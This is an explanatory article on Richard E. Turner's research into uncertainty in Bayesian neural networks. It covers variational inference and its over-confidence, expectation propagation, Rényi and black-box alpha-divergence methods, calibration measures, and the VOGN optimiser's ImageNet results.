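# Richard E. Turner's research on uncertainty in machine learning

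## Turner's work and the problem of approximating a posterior

Richard E. Turner is Professor of Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge. He works on probabilistic machine learning, the study of models that attach probabilities to their predictions and of the approximations that make those probabilities computable. He studied theoretical physics at Cambridge and took his doctorate at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London, according to his university staff profile, *Professor Richard E. Turner*. He is the Cambridge lead of the Probabilistic AI Hub of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. Six universities work together in the hub on the mathematics of probabilistic AI, according to Lancaster University's *Lancaster leads on new £9 million mathematics for AI research hub*. Much of his recent work concerns the weather.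 At Microsoft Research he co-led the team that built Aurora, a large AI model of the Earth system. He also led the research on Aardvark Weather, which turns raw observations into a forecast within minutes on a desktop computer, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fully AI driven weather prediction system could start revolution in forecasting*. He leads Cumulus, a project to develop forecasts some weeks ahead for farming in Ghana, Senegal and Kenya.

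Turner's work on uncertainty began during his years at the Gatsby Unit, before the weather models. Nearly all of it is joint work. His group page lists three of his 2016 co-authors, Yingzhen Li, Thang Bui and Mark Rowland, as former doctoral students. The work starts from a calculation that Bayesian statistics requires but nobody can carry out exactly for a neural network.

### The posterior

Training an ordinary neural network produces one value for each of its weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead. The modeller first chooses a prior $p_0(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Each data point $x_n$ then has a likelihood $p(x_n\mid\theta)$, the probability of that data point if the weights are $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines the two for a dataset $D$ of $N$ points:

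$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p_0(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(x_n\mid\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p_0(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}p(x_n\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The denominator $p(D)$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the prior on the weights.

The numerator is easy to compute for any given weights by running the network over the data and multiplying the likelihood by the prior. The denominator, $p(D)$, is hard because it is an integral with as many dimensions as the network has weights, and no formula solves it because the weights pass through nonlinear functions. Approximating the integral on a grid with ten values per weight would take $10^{1000}$ evaluations for even a tiny network of a thousand weights. Statisticians also use $p(D)$ to choose settings such as the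 assumed noise level, by picking the setting that makes the data most probable, so they can't do this directly when $p(D)$ is unavailable.

With a posterior in hand, prediction is a matter of averaging, as Hernández-Lobato, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Black-Box α-Divergence Minimization*, set out. For a new input $x_*$ the probability of an output $y_*$ is

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

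In practice, one draws, say, fifty sets of weights from an approximate posterior, runs the network with each, and averages the predictions.

The spread of those answers carries information that a single network lacks. Suppose the average comes out at a 50% chance that a scan shows a tumour. If every one of the fifty networks gives 50%, the scan itself is ambiguous, and more training scans of the same sort would not help. This is uncertainty due to noise (the literature calls it aleatoric). If half the networks give 99% and half give 1%, the data have not yet settled which weights are right, and more data could. This is uncertainty from lack of data, or epistemic uncertainty. For a numerical prediction the total variance splits cleanly into the two parts:

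$$\mathrm{Var}[y_*]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y_*\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}(y_*\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{lack of data}}.$$

With one fixed set of weights, the term for lack of data is zero by construction.

### Variational inference

The usual way round the integral is to choose a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ and fit it to the posterior. A common choice is the factorised Gaussian, also called mean-field, which treats every weight as independent of the others and so needs only a mean and a variance for each. Fitting requires a measure of distance, and variational inference uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the posterior. That divergence contains the unknown $p(D)$, but three lines of algebra remove the difficulty:

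$$\begin{aligned}\log p(D)&=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(\theta,D)}{p(\theta\mid D)}\right]\\&=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(\theta,D)}{q(\theta)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid D)}\right]\\&=\mathcal{L}(q)+\mathrm{KL}\big[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big].\end{aligned}$$

Here $p(\theta,D)$ is the numerator of Bayes' rule, which is easy to compute. A KL divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}(q)$ is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, $\log p(D)$. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, any change to $q$ that raises the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount. This turns an integration problem into an optimisation problem, which neural network software handles well.

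The price lies in the direction of the divergence. Written out, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p]=\int q(\theta)\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta\mid D)}\,d\theta.$$

The integrand is a logarithm weighted by $q(\theta)$. It is large where $q$ has mass and the posterior has almost none, because the logarithm is huge there, and it is close to zero where the posterior has mass and $q$ has almost none. If $q$ cannot match the posterior's shape, the integral is therefore smallest when $q$ stays within the region where the posterior has mass.

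If a Gaussian posterior over two weights has variance 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9 between them, the best factorised Gaussian has the correct mean but a variance of only $1-0.9^2=0.19$ for each weight, so its standard deviation is less than half the true one. *Rényi Divergence Variational Inference* (Li and Turner, 2016) shows the same effect in Bayesian linear regression, where the factorised Gaussian recovers the posterior mean but is over-confident. This over-confidence requires both the direction of the divergence and a family too simple for the posterior. If $q$ could match the posterior exactly, minimising the divergence would bring it to zero and recover the correct variances.

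### Two problems in time series

Turner's work on this began with models of time series. Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, examined a procedure that alternates between fitting $q$ to the hidden variables of a model and adjusting the model's parameters to raise the same lower bound. A shorter version under the same title, by Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), contains the algebra. This bound is also used when the unknowns are network weights rather than hidden states.

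Their simplest model is a hidden quantity that drifts over time. Each value $x_t$ equals $\lambda$ times the previous value plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $\lambda$ close to 1 means slow drift. If $q$ treats every time step as independent, the update for $x_t$ depends on its neighbours only through their means, because their variances enter as constants that drop out on normalisation. Uncertainty at one time step therefore doesn't carry over to the next, and $q(x_t)$ is as narrow as it would be if the neighbouring values were known for certain.

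The *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning* gives the ratio of $q$'s variance to the true variance as $1-\lambda^2$. For $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.999, $q$ has between 20% and 0.2% of the variance it should have. An independent $q$ misses the dependence between time steps, and it becomes narrower as that dependence gets stronger. Turner and Sahani warn that the uncertainty can look smallest where the approximation is poorest.

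The other problem they identified is that parameter estimates can be biased. The procedure maximises the log marginal likelihood minus the KL divergence, and the divergence changes with the parameters. If it is small in one region and large in another, the peak of the bound shifts towards the region where the bound is tight. Turner and colleagues showed this in a model small enough to solve exactly, with two hidden chains and two time steps. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens the correlations that $q$ leaves out, so the bound loosens and the estimate of $\lambda$ comes out too low. Even a drop from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the time over which past states influence the process from about 100 steps to about 10.

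A tighter bound does not always give better parameters. When the observation noise was unknown, a $q$ that kept the correlations over time overestimated it, and a $q$ that kept the correlations between the chains underestimated it. The fully factorised $q$ had the loosest bound, but its estimate fell between the other two and could be the most accurate. The accuracy of learning depends on how much the looseness of the bound varies with the parameters, not on how loose the bound is. Replacing $q$ with a single best guess was far worse, because it drove the estimated noise to zero.

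More data does not generally remove the bias. *Variational Bayes in State Space Models* (2021) gives a linear Gaussian example in which the variational estimate of a parameter converges to the true value only if that value is zero. The bias also appears outside time series. In Li and Turner's regression, the bound is tightest when the assumed noise is very large, so the fitted noise level is too high. Combined with the over-confident $q$, this means the model understates its uncertainty from lack of data and overstates its uncertainty due to noise, so the total may look reasonable even though the split between the two is wrong.

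### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation, the main rival to variational inference, approximates each data point's likelihood with a simple factor $f_n(\theta)$, usually Gaussian, so that $q(\theta)\propto p_0(\theta)\prod_n f_n(\theta)$. The algorithm refines the factors one at a time. It divides $f_n$ out of $q$ and multiplies in the true likelihood of that data point. The new $q$ is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the resulting distribution. Dividing the new $q$ by the prior and the other factors gives the new $f_n$.

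Matching the mean and covariance minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the hybrid to $q$. This direction penalises $q$ for missing mass, so it removes the tendency towards narrow approximations. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues note that expectation propagation often does better than variational inference when $q$ is factorised, and that variational inference does poorly on likelihoods with sharp edges. However, each update is a good fit for one data point, and *Expectation propagation as a way of life* (2014) points out that good local fits do not guarantee the smallest divergence from the whole posterior to $q$.

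Memory is the more practical obstacle. The algorithm has to divide out the old factor at every update, so it must store every factor. With $N$ data points, $D$ weights and full covariances, that takes on the order of $ND^2$ numbers. For a million data points and a hundred weights, this is ten billion numbers, or about 80 gigabytes, whereas a variational $q$ would need ten thousand numbers.

Skipping the division saves the memory, but every pass over the data then counts the same evidence again, and the variance of $q$ shrinks towards zero. In *Stochastic Expectation Propagation*, Li, Hernández-Lobato and Turner (2015) instead stored one shared factor that represents the average effect of a data point, and divided out a single copy of it at each update. This cuts memory by a factor of $N$, and in their experiments it performed almost as well as the full method. They worried that one average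 factor might be too crude when data points have very different effects on the posterior, and proposed separate factors for separate groups of data.

The standard updates of expectation propagation are also not guaranteed to converge. Variational inference increases a bound, so its progress is easy to check, but these updates don't increase any such bound. Double-loop versions of expectation propagation are guaranteed to converge. *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation* (2024) describes how they repeat an inner update until it converges before taking each outer step. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues judged that this often takes too many iterations to be useful. Both they and Li and Turner worked instead with alpha-divergences, a family of measures that includes both directions of the KL divergence as special cases.

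### Calibration and how to measure it

An over-narrow $q$ understates uncertainty about the weights, but users see only the predictions. Errors in $q$ may hardly affect the predictions or may ruin them, so the predictions need to be tested separately.

The standard test of a model's uncertainty estimates is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model makes predictions with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Researchers measure miscalibration by grouping predictions of similar confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. The result is the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

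Suppose a model makes 200 predictions. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 90%, and 75 of those are correct. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 60%, and 58 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.02. Because the groups are equal in size, the expected calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.085. Nearly all of that error comes from the 90% group, but a reader who sees only the 0.085 cannot tell.

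It is also easy to get a perfect calibration score with useless forecasts. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. A colleague who says 50% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is right about both frequencies, also has zero calibration error, but her forecasts can help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

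Test log-likelihood distinguishes the two forecasters. It is the average log probability a model gave to the true answers on unseen data, and higher is better. The constant forecaster scores about −0.61 (in natural logarithms) and her colleague about −0.51. The measure also penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. A probability of 1% on the true answer contributes −4.6, against −0.7 for a probability of 50%. Its weakness is that it combines accuracy and calibration, so a better score may come from an improvement in either.

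## Two 2016 papers on alpha-divergences

The width of a fitted factorised Gaussian $q$ depends on which divergence the modeller minimises, and Li and Turner give an exact formula for this width in the case of two weights. They fit $q$ to a correlated Gaussian posterior by minimising Rényi's alpha-divergence, whose parameter alpha the modeller chooses. Setting alpha to 1 gives the KL divergence of ordinary variational inference.

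Let $\Lambda$ be the posterior's precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance matrix. Write $c$ for the correlation between the two weights, so that $c^2=\Lambda_{12}^2/(\Lambda_{11}\Lambda_{22})$. The best factorised $q$ has the correct means, and its variance for weight $i$ is $1/(\rho_\alpha\Lambda_{ii})$, where

$$\rho_\alpha=1-\frac{1-\sqrt{1-4\alpha(1-\alpha)\,c^2}}{2\alpha}.$$

If $\Lambda_{11}=\Lambda_{22}=1$ and $\Lambda_{12}=0.9$, then $c^2=0.81$ and each weight has a true variance of $1/(1-0.81)=5.26$. At alpha = 0.5, both $2\alpha$ and $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$ equal 1, so $\rho_\alpha=\sqrt{1-0.81}=0.436$ and the variance of $q$ is $1/0.436=2.29$. The last column below gives the share of one weight's true posterior that lies inside the 95% interval of $q$.

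| Alpha | Variance of $q$ | True coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| towards $+\infty$ | 0.53 | 46% |
| 1 (variational inference) | 1.00 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 80% |
| towards 0 | 5.26 | 95% |
| towards $-\infty$ | 10.00 | 99% |

Getting each weight's variance right does not guarantee good predictions. The two weights have a correlation of −0.9, which a factorised $q$ leaves out at every alpha. Whether a prediction adds the weights or subtracts one from the other, $q$ gives it a variance of 2 at alpha = 1 and 10.5 as alpha approaches 0. The true variance is 1.05 for the sum and 20 for the difference, so the best alpha depends on the inputs even in this small problem.

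### The variational Rényi bound

Rényi's divergence from $q$ to the posterior is

$$D_\alpha[q\,\|\,p]=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int q(\theta)^{\alpha}\,p(\theta\mid D)^{1-\alpha}\,d\theta.$$

When alpha is above 1, the integrand becomes huge wherever $q$ has mass and the posterior has almost none, so the best $q$ stays well inside the posterior (zero-forcing). When alpha is between 0 and 1, the integral measures overlap, so a $q$ that covers more of the posterior scores better (mass-covering).

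Subtracting this divergence from $\log p(D)$ gives the variational Rényi bound, just as subtracting the KL divergence gives the usual lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha(q)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(\theta,D)}{q(\theta)}\right)^{1-\alpha}\right].$$

The bound never rises as alpha increases. It equals the usual lower bound at alpha = 1, lies between that bound and $\log p(D)$ for alpha between 0 and 1, and is at least $\log p(D)$ for negative alpha. At alpha = 0 it equals $\log p(D)$ for every $q$ that covers the posterior's support, so it cannot be used to choose among them. In Li and Turner's regression example, an intermediate value, alpha = 0.5, reduces the bias in the fitted noise level. Turner and Sahani had found this kind of bias in time series.

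For a neural network nobody can compute the expectation inside the logarithm, so Li and Turner estimate it with $K$ samples from $q$. Writing $r_k=p(\theta_k,D)/q(\theta_k)$ for the ratio at sample $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_K=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\left(\frac{r_1^{\,1-\alpha}+\dots+r_K^{\,1-\alpha}}{K}\right).$$

With a single sample, the power cancels against the factor in front and leaves $\log r_1$, whose average is the ordinary variational bound for any alpha. Suppose that alpha is 0.5 and the ratio is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The ordinary bound is 1.10 and the exact Rényi bound is 1.39. The estimate averages 1.10 with one sample and 1.24 with two, approaching 1.39 only as the number of samples grows. Li and Turner conjectured that the sampled method therefore behaves as if alpha were closer to 1, and suggested choosing a value further from 1 to compensate.

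To train the model, they write each sample as the mean of $q$ plus its standard deviation times random noise, so that gradients can pass through the sample to the parameters of $q$. The gradient is a weighted sum over samples:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat w_k\,\nabla\log\frac{p(\theta_k,D)}{q(\theta_k)},\qquad \hat w_k=\frac{r_k^{\,1-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,1-\alpha}}.$$

A high ratio means $q$ has too little mass at that point, and lowering alpha puts more weight there. For two samples with ratios 1 and 9, the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 at alpha = 1, 0.25 and 0.75 at alpha = 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9 at alpha = 0. As alpha goes to minus infinity, the sample with the highest ratio gets all the weight. Li and Turner call this case VR-max. It needs only one backward pass through the network per step, however many samples it draws.

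They tested VR-max on variational auto-encoders, image models in which each image has its own hidden variables. Here $q$ approximates the posterior over those variables, and the network weights have single values. They mainly compared VR-max with the importance weighted auto-encoder, which corresponds to alpha = 0 with a finite number of samples. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with 50 samples and one layer of hidden variables, the test log-likelihood was −84.81 for VR-max, −84.80 for the importance weighted version and −86.35 for the standard auto-encoder. On a set of face images, VR-max took 9.7 seconds per pass through the data on a CPU, against 29.0 seconds for the importance weighted version, though the advantage shrinks on a single GPU. The largest of the 50 sample weights held more than 75% of the total, which helps explain why discarding the other 49 samples made so little difference.

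### Black-box alpha

The Rényi bound is awkward to use on large datasets because its logarithm sits outside a product over all the data points, so the bound does not split into a sum that small batches can estimate. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues started from expectation propagation and obtained an objective that does split.

More precisely, they started from power expectation propagation. Where the standard algorithm swaps a data point's whole factor $f_n$ for its whole likelihood, the power version removes $f_n^\alpha$ and inserts $p(x_n\mid\theta)^\alpha$ before it matches moments. Its solutions are stationary points of an energy function, which approximates $-\log p(D)$:

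$$E=\log Z_0-\log Z_q-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(x_n\mid\theta)}{f_n(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where $Z_0$ and $Z_q$ are the normalising constants of the prior and of $q$.

The next step is to tie the factors together by setting $f_n=f$ for every data point. Since $q$ is then proportional to $p_0f^N$, the algorithm can work out $f$ from $q$ and needs to store only $q$ and the prior. Stochastic expectation propagation also ties the factors, but in its update rule, and it had no known energy function. Tying them in the energy gives an explicit function that gradient descent can minimise without a double loop. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues proved that this function has a lower bound when alpha is at most $N$.

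The method then estimates the sum over data from a small batch, and each expectation from $K$ samples of $q$. Automatic differentiation derives the gradients from the program code, so a user with a new model only has to write code for its likelihood, which is why the method is called black-box alpha. The logarithm biases this estimate too, but only slightly in the paper's test on the Boston housing data. With alpha = 0.5 and ten samples, the gradient had a bias of about 0.001, compared with a standard deviation of about 12 from the random choice of batches.

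Tying the factors this way means that, for non-zero alpha, the method can miss the exact posterior even when $q$ is flexible enough to match it. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues show this with two data points and two independent weights, each with a true posterior variance of 0.5. Their formula gives a fitted variance of 0.535 at alpha = 0.5 and 0.577 at alpha = 1. The error arises because the method averages the moments of distributions that each include one data point's exact likelihood, whereas the exact answer requires averaging their precisions. The researchers expect the solution to approach that of power expectation propagation as the dataset grows.

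The two papers also use different scales for alpha, so although both recommend 0.5 as a good general choice, they are recommending very different settings. On the black-box alpha scale, variational inference is the limit at 0, and alpha = 1 resembles expectation propagation. On the Rényi scale, variational inference is at 1. With N data points and one data point per batch, black-box alpha equals $N(1-\alpha_{\text{Rényi}})$, so for 1,000 data points a black-box alpha of 0.5 corresponds to a Rényi alpha of 0.9995. Li and Turner's network experiments use the Rényi scale, since their appendix labels the column for alpha = 1.0 as variational inference. With the batches of 32 they used, their formula for a Rényi alpha of 0.5 on 500 data points raises each likelihood in the batch to a power of about 8, whereas a black-box alpha of 0.5 raises it to the power 0.5.

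### Predictions from Bayesian neural networks

The clearest gain came on data from the Harvard Clean Energy Project, where the task was to predict how efficiently a molecule would convert sunlight in a solar cell. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on 50,000 molecules and tested them on 10,000, with 20 random initialisations. Test log-likelihood was −0.74 at alpha = 0.5, −0.93 at alpha = 1 and −1.38 for variational inference. The gain of 0.64 over variational inference means that the probability density at the true values nearly doubled, as a geometric average. Prediction error also fell, from 1.14 to 1.08. The noise variance was fixed in advance, which may have widened the gap, because a model with an over-narrow $q$ could not compensate by raising its noise estimate.

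On MNIST classification, the order reversed. Alpha = −1, which makes $q$ narrower than variational inference does, had the best test log-likelihood and the lowest error, at 1.33%, compared with 1.36% for variational inference and 1.44% for alpha = 0.5. On a set of smaller regression problems, no single value of alpha was always best, but 0.5 did well overall.

Li and Turner compared five values of the Rényi alpha on ten regression datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. Alpha = 0.5 had the best average rank for test log-likelihood, but ranks don't reflect the size of the differences. It beat variational inference on five datasets, by at most 0.06. Variational inference did better on four, including by 0.63 on a dataset about the energy use of buildings and by 2.91 on one about naval engines. Its average test log-likelihood over all ten datasets was about 0.34 higher.

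They also concluded that mass-covering settings give better-calibrated uncertainty. Their evidence is prediction error and test log-likelihood, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. They report no direct measure of calibration, such as interval coverage or expected calibration error.

Koermer and Klein (2025), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, later scored the intervals directly in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*. They trained small Bayesian networks on two synthetic problems, with 750 combinations of settings for each problem and divergence. Their interval score penalises wide intervals and true values that fall outside them. In the problem with two inputs, a Rényi alpha near 1 gave the lowest prediction error and one near 0 gave the best interval score, which fits Li and Turner's account. In the problem with one input,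 no value was clearly best. The learning rate mattered far more than alpha in both problems, so it is probably the better setting to tune first.

### The difficulty with many dimensions

A sampled method may also fail to minimise the divergence it targets. Geffner and Domke (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*, tested this on problems where they could find the best $q$ by other means. One target was a Gaussian in 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions, and $q$ had a single variance to fit. They ran Li and Turner's estimator at alpha = 0.5 alongside four others. The methods generally worked in 10 dimensions, but in higher dimensions their answers moved towards that of ordinary variational inference, even with 1,000 samples per gradient. The same happened in logistic regression, where extra samples improved the variances with 61 weights but made little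 difference with 120.

The cause is the ratios $r_k$. The logarithm of a ratio sums a contribution from every dimension, so its spread grows with the number of dimensions, and one sample ends up with nearly all the weight. In the Gaussian test with 100 or more dimensions, the two largest weights held almost all of the total, however many samples there were. The same concentration allowed VR-max to replace the competing method with less computation. Geffner and Domke found this failure somewhat reassuring, because a modeller who misses the intended divergence still gets a reasonable approximation.

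Unbiased estimators avoid the drift but are noisy. *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization* (2020), by the same two researchers, analysed the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient, which compares its true size with its random variation. When the target and $q$ are both factorised, the ratio for ordinary variational inference does not depend on the number of dimensions. For other alpha-divergences, every extra dimension in which $q$ is wrong multiplies the ratio by a number below 1. If that number is 0.9, 127 extra dimensions shrink the ratio to about 1.5 millionths of its original value. In a 128-dimensional test, variational inference converged in about 30 steps, while the other settings barely moved in 1,000 steps, even with 10,000 samples per gradient.

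Daudel, Benton and colleagues (2022) partly defended Li and Turner's method in *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders*. Its gradient is biased for the Rényi bound but unbiased for the average value of the $K$-sample estimate. For alpha from 0 up to 1, that average is itself a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, so the algorithm has a sound objective and, under suitable conditions, is guaranteed to converge. They also proved that more samples improve the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient for $q$ when alpha is strictly between 0 and 1, but worsen it when alpha = 0.

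Daudel and colleagues themselves showed that this defence does not remove the problem of dimension. In one of their examples, the mean of $q$ is wrong by one standard deviation in every dimension. With 100 dimensions and alpha = 0.5, their formula implies that it takes more than 70 billion samples to bring the sampling error in the bound below 1. They proved that unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, one weight dominates and the bound has little advantage over the ordinary bound.

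This objection applies less to black-box alpha, which Geffner and Domke did not test. The method's weights depend on the likelihood of one data point at a time, which should vary much less between samples than a ratio for the whole posterior. The Clean Energy networks had about 365,000 weights, and changing alpha still had a large effect on their predictions. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't prove that the fitted $q$ minimised the divergence.

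### Uses in 2026

Statisticians have since applied the Rényi bound to regression problems with far more variables than observations, where most coefficients are zero. Bsila, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Rényi's α-divergence variational Bayes for spike-and-slab high-dimensional linear regression*, built one algorithm on Li and Turner's sampled bound and another on direct updates of each coefficient. In simulations, both performed about as well as leading Bayesian variable-selection methods. The best alpha again varied, this time with the number of non-zero coefficients.

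A second use is calibrating simulators when more than one region of parameter values fits the data. Luweh Adjim Ngarti, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *Rényi-Regularized Flow-Based Variational Inference for Bayesian Calibration*, studied a posterior with two peaks, either of which explains the observations. They kept the ordinary variational objective and added a Rényi divergence from the prior to $q$, which penalizes $q$ for giving too little probability to regions that are plausible under the prior. The number of runs that nearly lost one peak fell from four in eight to two in eight, but two of the four measures of distance from the true posterior got worse. The improvement could easily be due to chance, because there were only eight runs and the setting was picked from 18 combinations.

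## Training large networks with Bayesian methods

ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, has about 11 million weights, some thirty times as many as the Clean Energy networks of 2016. When Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues wrote *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), they knew of no variational results for complex networks on problems the size of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The obstacle was slow convergence. The direct method, Bayes by Backprop, treats the mean and standard deviation of each weight as two ordinary parameters and runs gradient descent on the lower bound. On LeNet-5, a small image network, it needed 800 passes through the data (epochs) to reach 64.6% accuracy, while the popular optimiser Adam reached 67.7% in 210. The researchers could not get Bayes by Backprop to work on larger networks. They kept the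 factorised Gaussian and the KL divergence of ordinary variational inference but changed the optimiser.

Turner was one of seven authors. According to the paper's contributions statement, Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, Anirudh Jain and Runa Eschenhagen conceived the idea. Turner took part in later discussions, made suggestions on the uncertainty experiments and helped edit the manuscript. Khan, of the RIKEN research institute in Japan, led the project with help from Siddharth Swaroop at Cambridge.

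### VOGN beside Adam

Adam keeps a running average $s$ of the squared gradient for each weight and divides each step by $\sqrt{s}$, so weights with large gradients take smaller steps. In 2018 Khan and five co-authors showed that variational inference leads to a very similar update if it uses natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the distribution $q$ and not by how much it changes $q$'s parameters. They called one such method Variational Online Gauss-Newton, or VOGN. Leaving out momentum, one step for a single weight goes as follows:

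1. Draw a value from $q$: $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Adam works with its one current value.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on each of the $M$ examples in the batch. Adam needs only their mean, $\bar g$.
3. Average the squares, and update $s\leftarrow(1-\beta)s+\beta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i^2$. Adam uses $\bar g^{\,2}$ in place of the average of squares.
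4. Move the mean: $\mu\leftarrow\mu-\alpha\,(\bar g+\tilde\delta\mu)/(s+\tilde\delta)$. The prior term $\tilde\delta$ is the prior precision divided by the dataset size $N$. Adam divides by $\sqrt{s}$.
5. Read off the variance: $\sigma^2=1/\big(N(s+\tilde\delta)\big)$. Adam has no counterpart to this step.

Suppose a batch of four examples gives a weight the gradients 3, −3, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0, so Adam adds 0 to its running average of squared gradients. VOGN uses the mean of their squares, which is 5. With $N=1{,}000$ and a negligible prior term, its variance for the weight is $1/5{,}000$, a standard deviation of about 0.014. The mean square approximates the curvature of the loss, and a sharply curved loss means that the data determine the weight precisely. If the mean square were replaced with 0, the formula would return the prior variance, as if the model had seen no data.

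Adam's $s$ also depends on the batch size $M$. Near a minimum, the gradients of individual examples almost cancel, so the expected square of a batch's mean gradient is roughly the mean squared per-example gradient divided by $M$. With the ImageNet batches of 4,096, a standard deviation computed from $s$ would be about 64 times too large if the prior term were negligible.

VOGN uses little more memory than Adam, since $s$ provides both the step size and the variance. It is slower because it needs each example's gradient, and deep-learning software normally returns only the batch average. Even with special code the team wrote to get these gradients, VOGN took two to five times as long as Adam.

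### Borrowed techniques and a rescaled dataset

Because their method resembles Adam, Osawa and colleagues could reuse established techniques for training large networks, including momentum and Adam's weight initialisation and learning-rate schedule. They also used batch normalisation, which keeps the inputs to each layer on a steady scale, but did not model uncertainty in its parameters. Each graphics processor (GPU) drew its own weights from $q$, so averaging across processors also reduced the sampling noise.

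Data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image, slightly hurt both accuracy and calibration when used directly. The researchers reasoned that the copies amount to extra data, so they replaced $N$ with $\rho N$. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, they counted five crops and two orientations, so $\rho=10$. They used $\rho=5$ for ImageNet. In the four-gradient example, a $\rho$ of 10 would cut the standard deviation from 0.014 to 0.0045.

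They also used tempering, which multiplies the KL term of the objective by a number $\tau$. A value below 1 weakens the pull of the prior and makes $q$ narrower. On the smaller networks $\tau$ started between 0.05 and 0.5 and rose to 1 during training, and on both ResNets it was 1 throughout. Rescaling $N$ has the same effect, however:

$$\rho N\,\mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}]+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}=\rho\left(N\,\mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss}]+\frac{\tau}{\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

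With $\tau=1$ and $\rho=5$, the KL term had a fifth of its normal weight, so the ImageNet network's posterior was tempered.

To keep the noise small, a damping constant was added to $s+\tilde\delta$, which narrowed $q$ further. On ImageNet, if the data contain no information about a weight, it should keep its prior variance of 0.0075, but with the published settings it gets about 0.0013.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

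The team trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with 128 GPUs. They compared VOGN with Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and MC-dropout, which switches off random network units at test time and averages the predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.79% | 0.067 | 44 |
| Adam | 66.39% | 0.064 | 44 |
| MC-dropout | 65.64% | 0.012 | 46 |
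| VOGN | 67.38% | 0.029 | 76 |

VOGN had less than half the calibration error of Adam and SGD, and its accuracy was between theirs. It also overfitted less, with training accuracy 6.5 points above validation accuracy, compared with 14.6 points for Adam. MC-dropout was the best calibrated method, which Osawa and colleagues attributed to an "excessively tuned" dropout rate. That is a weak defence, because VOGN also has a prior precision, a damping constant, $\rho$ and $\tau$ to set. Osawa and colleagues also tuned every method on the same validation images that they used for the comparison, so all of these figures are probably somewhat better than they would be on new images.

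On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, VOGN had a lower calibration error than Adam (0.040 against 0.082) but was less accurate (84.27% against 86.00%). With LeNet-5, the two were about equally accurate, and Adam was better calibrated (0.021 against 0.046). The researchers suggested that LeNet-5 underfits because it is so small, which leaves little over-confidence to correct.

They made 15 comparisons, using five combinations of dataset and network and three measures: log-likelihood, calibration error, and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They reported that VOGN was best or tied for best on 10 and second on the other five. In their table, VOGN is strictly best on eight and trails Adam by 0.001 on two more, which can fairly be called ties. But it was not second on all of the other five. On LeNet-5 its calibration error was third best, just behind Bayes by Backprop, and on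 ImageNet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than that of SGD, Adam or MC-dropout.

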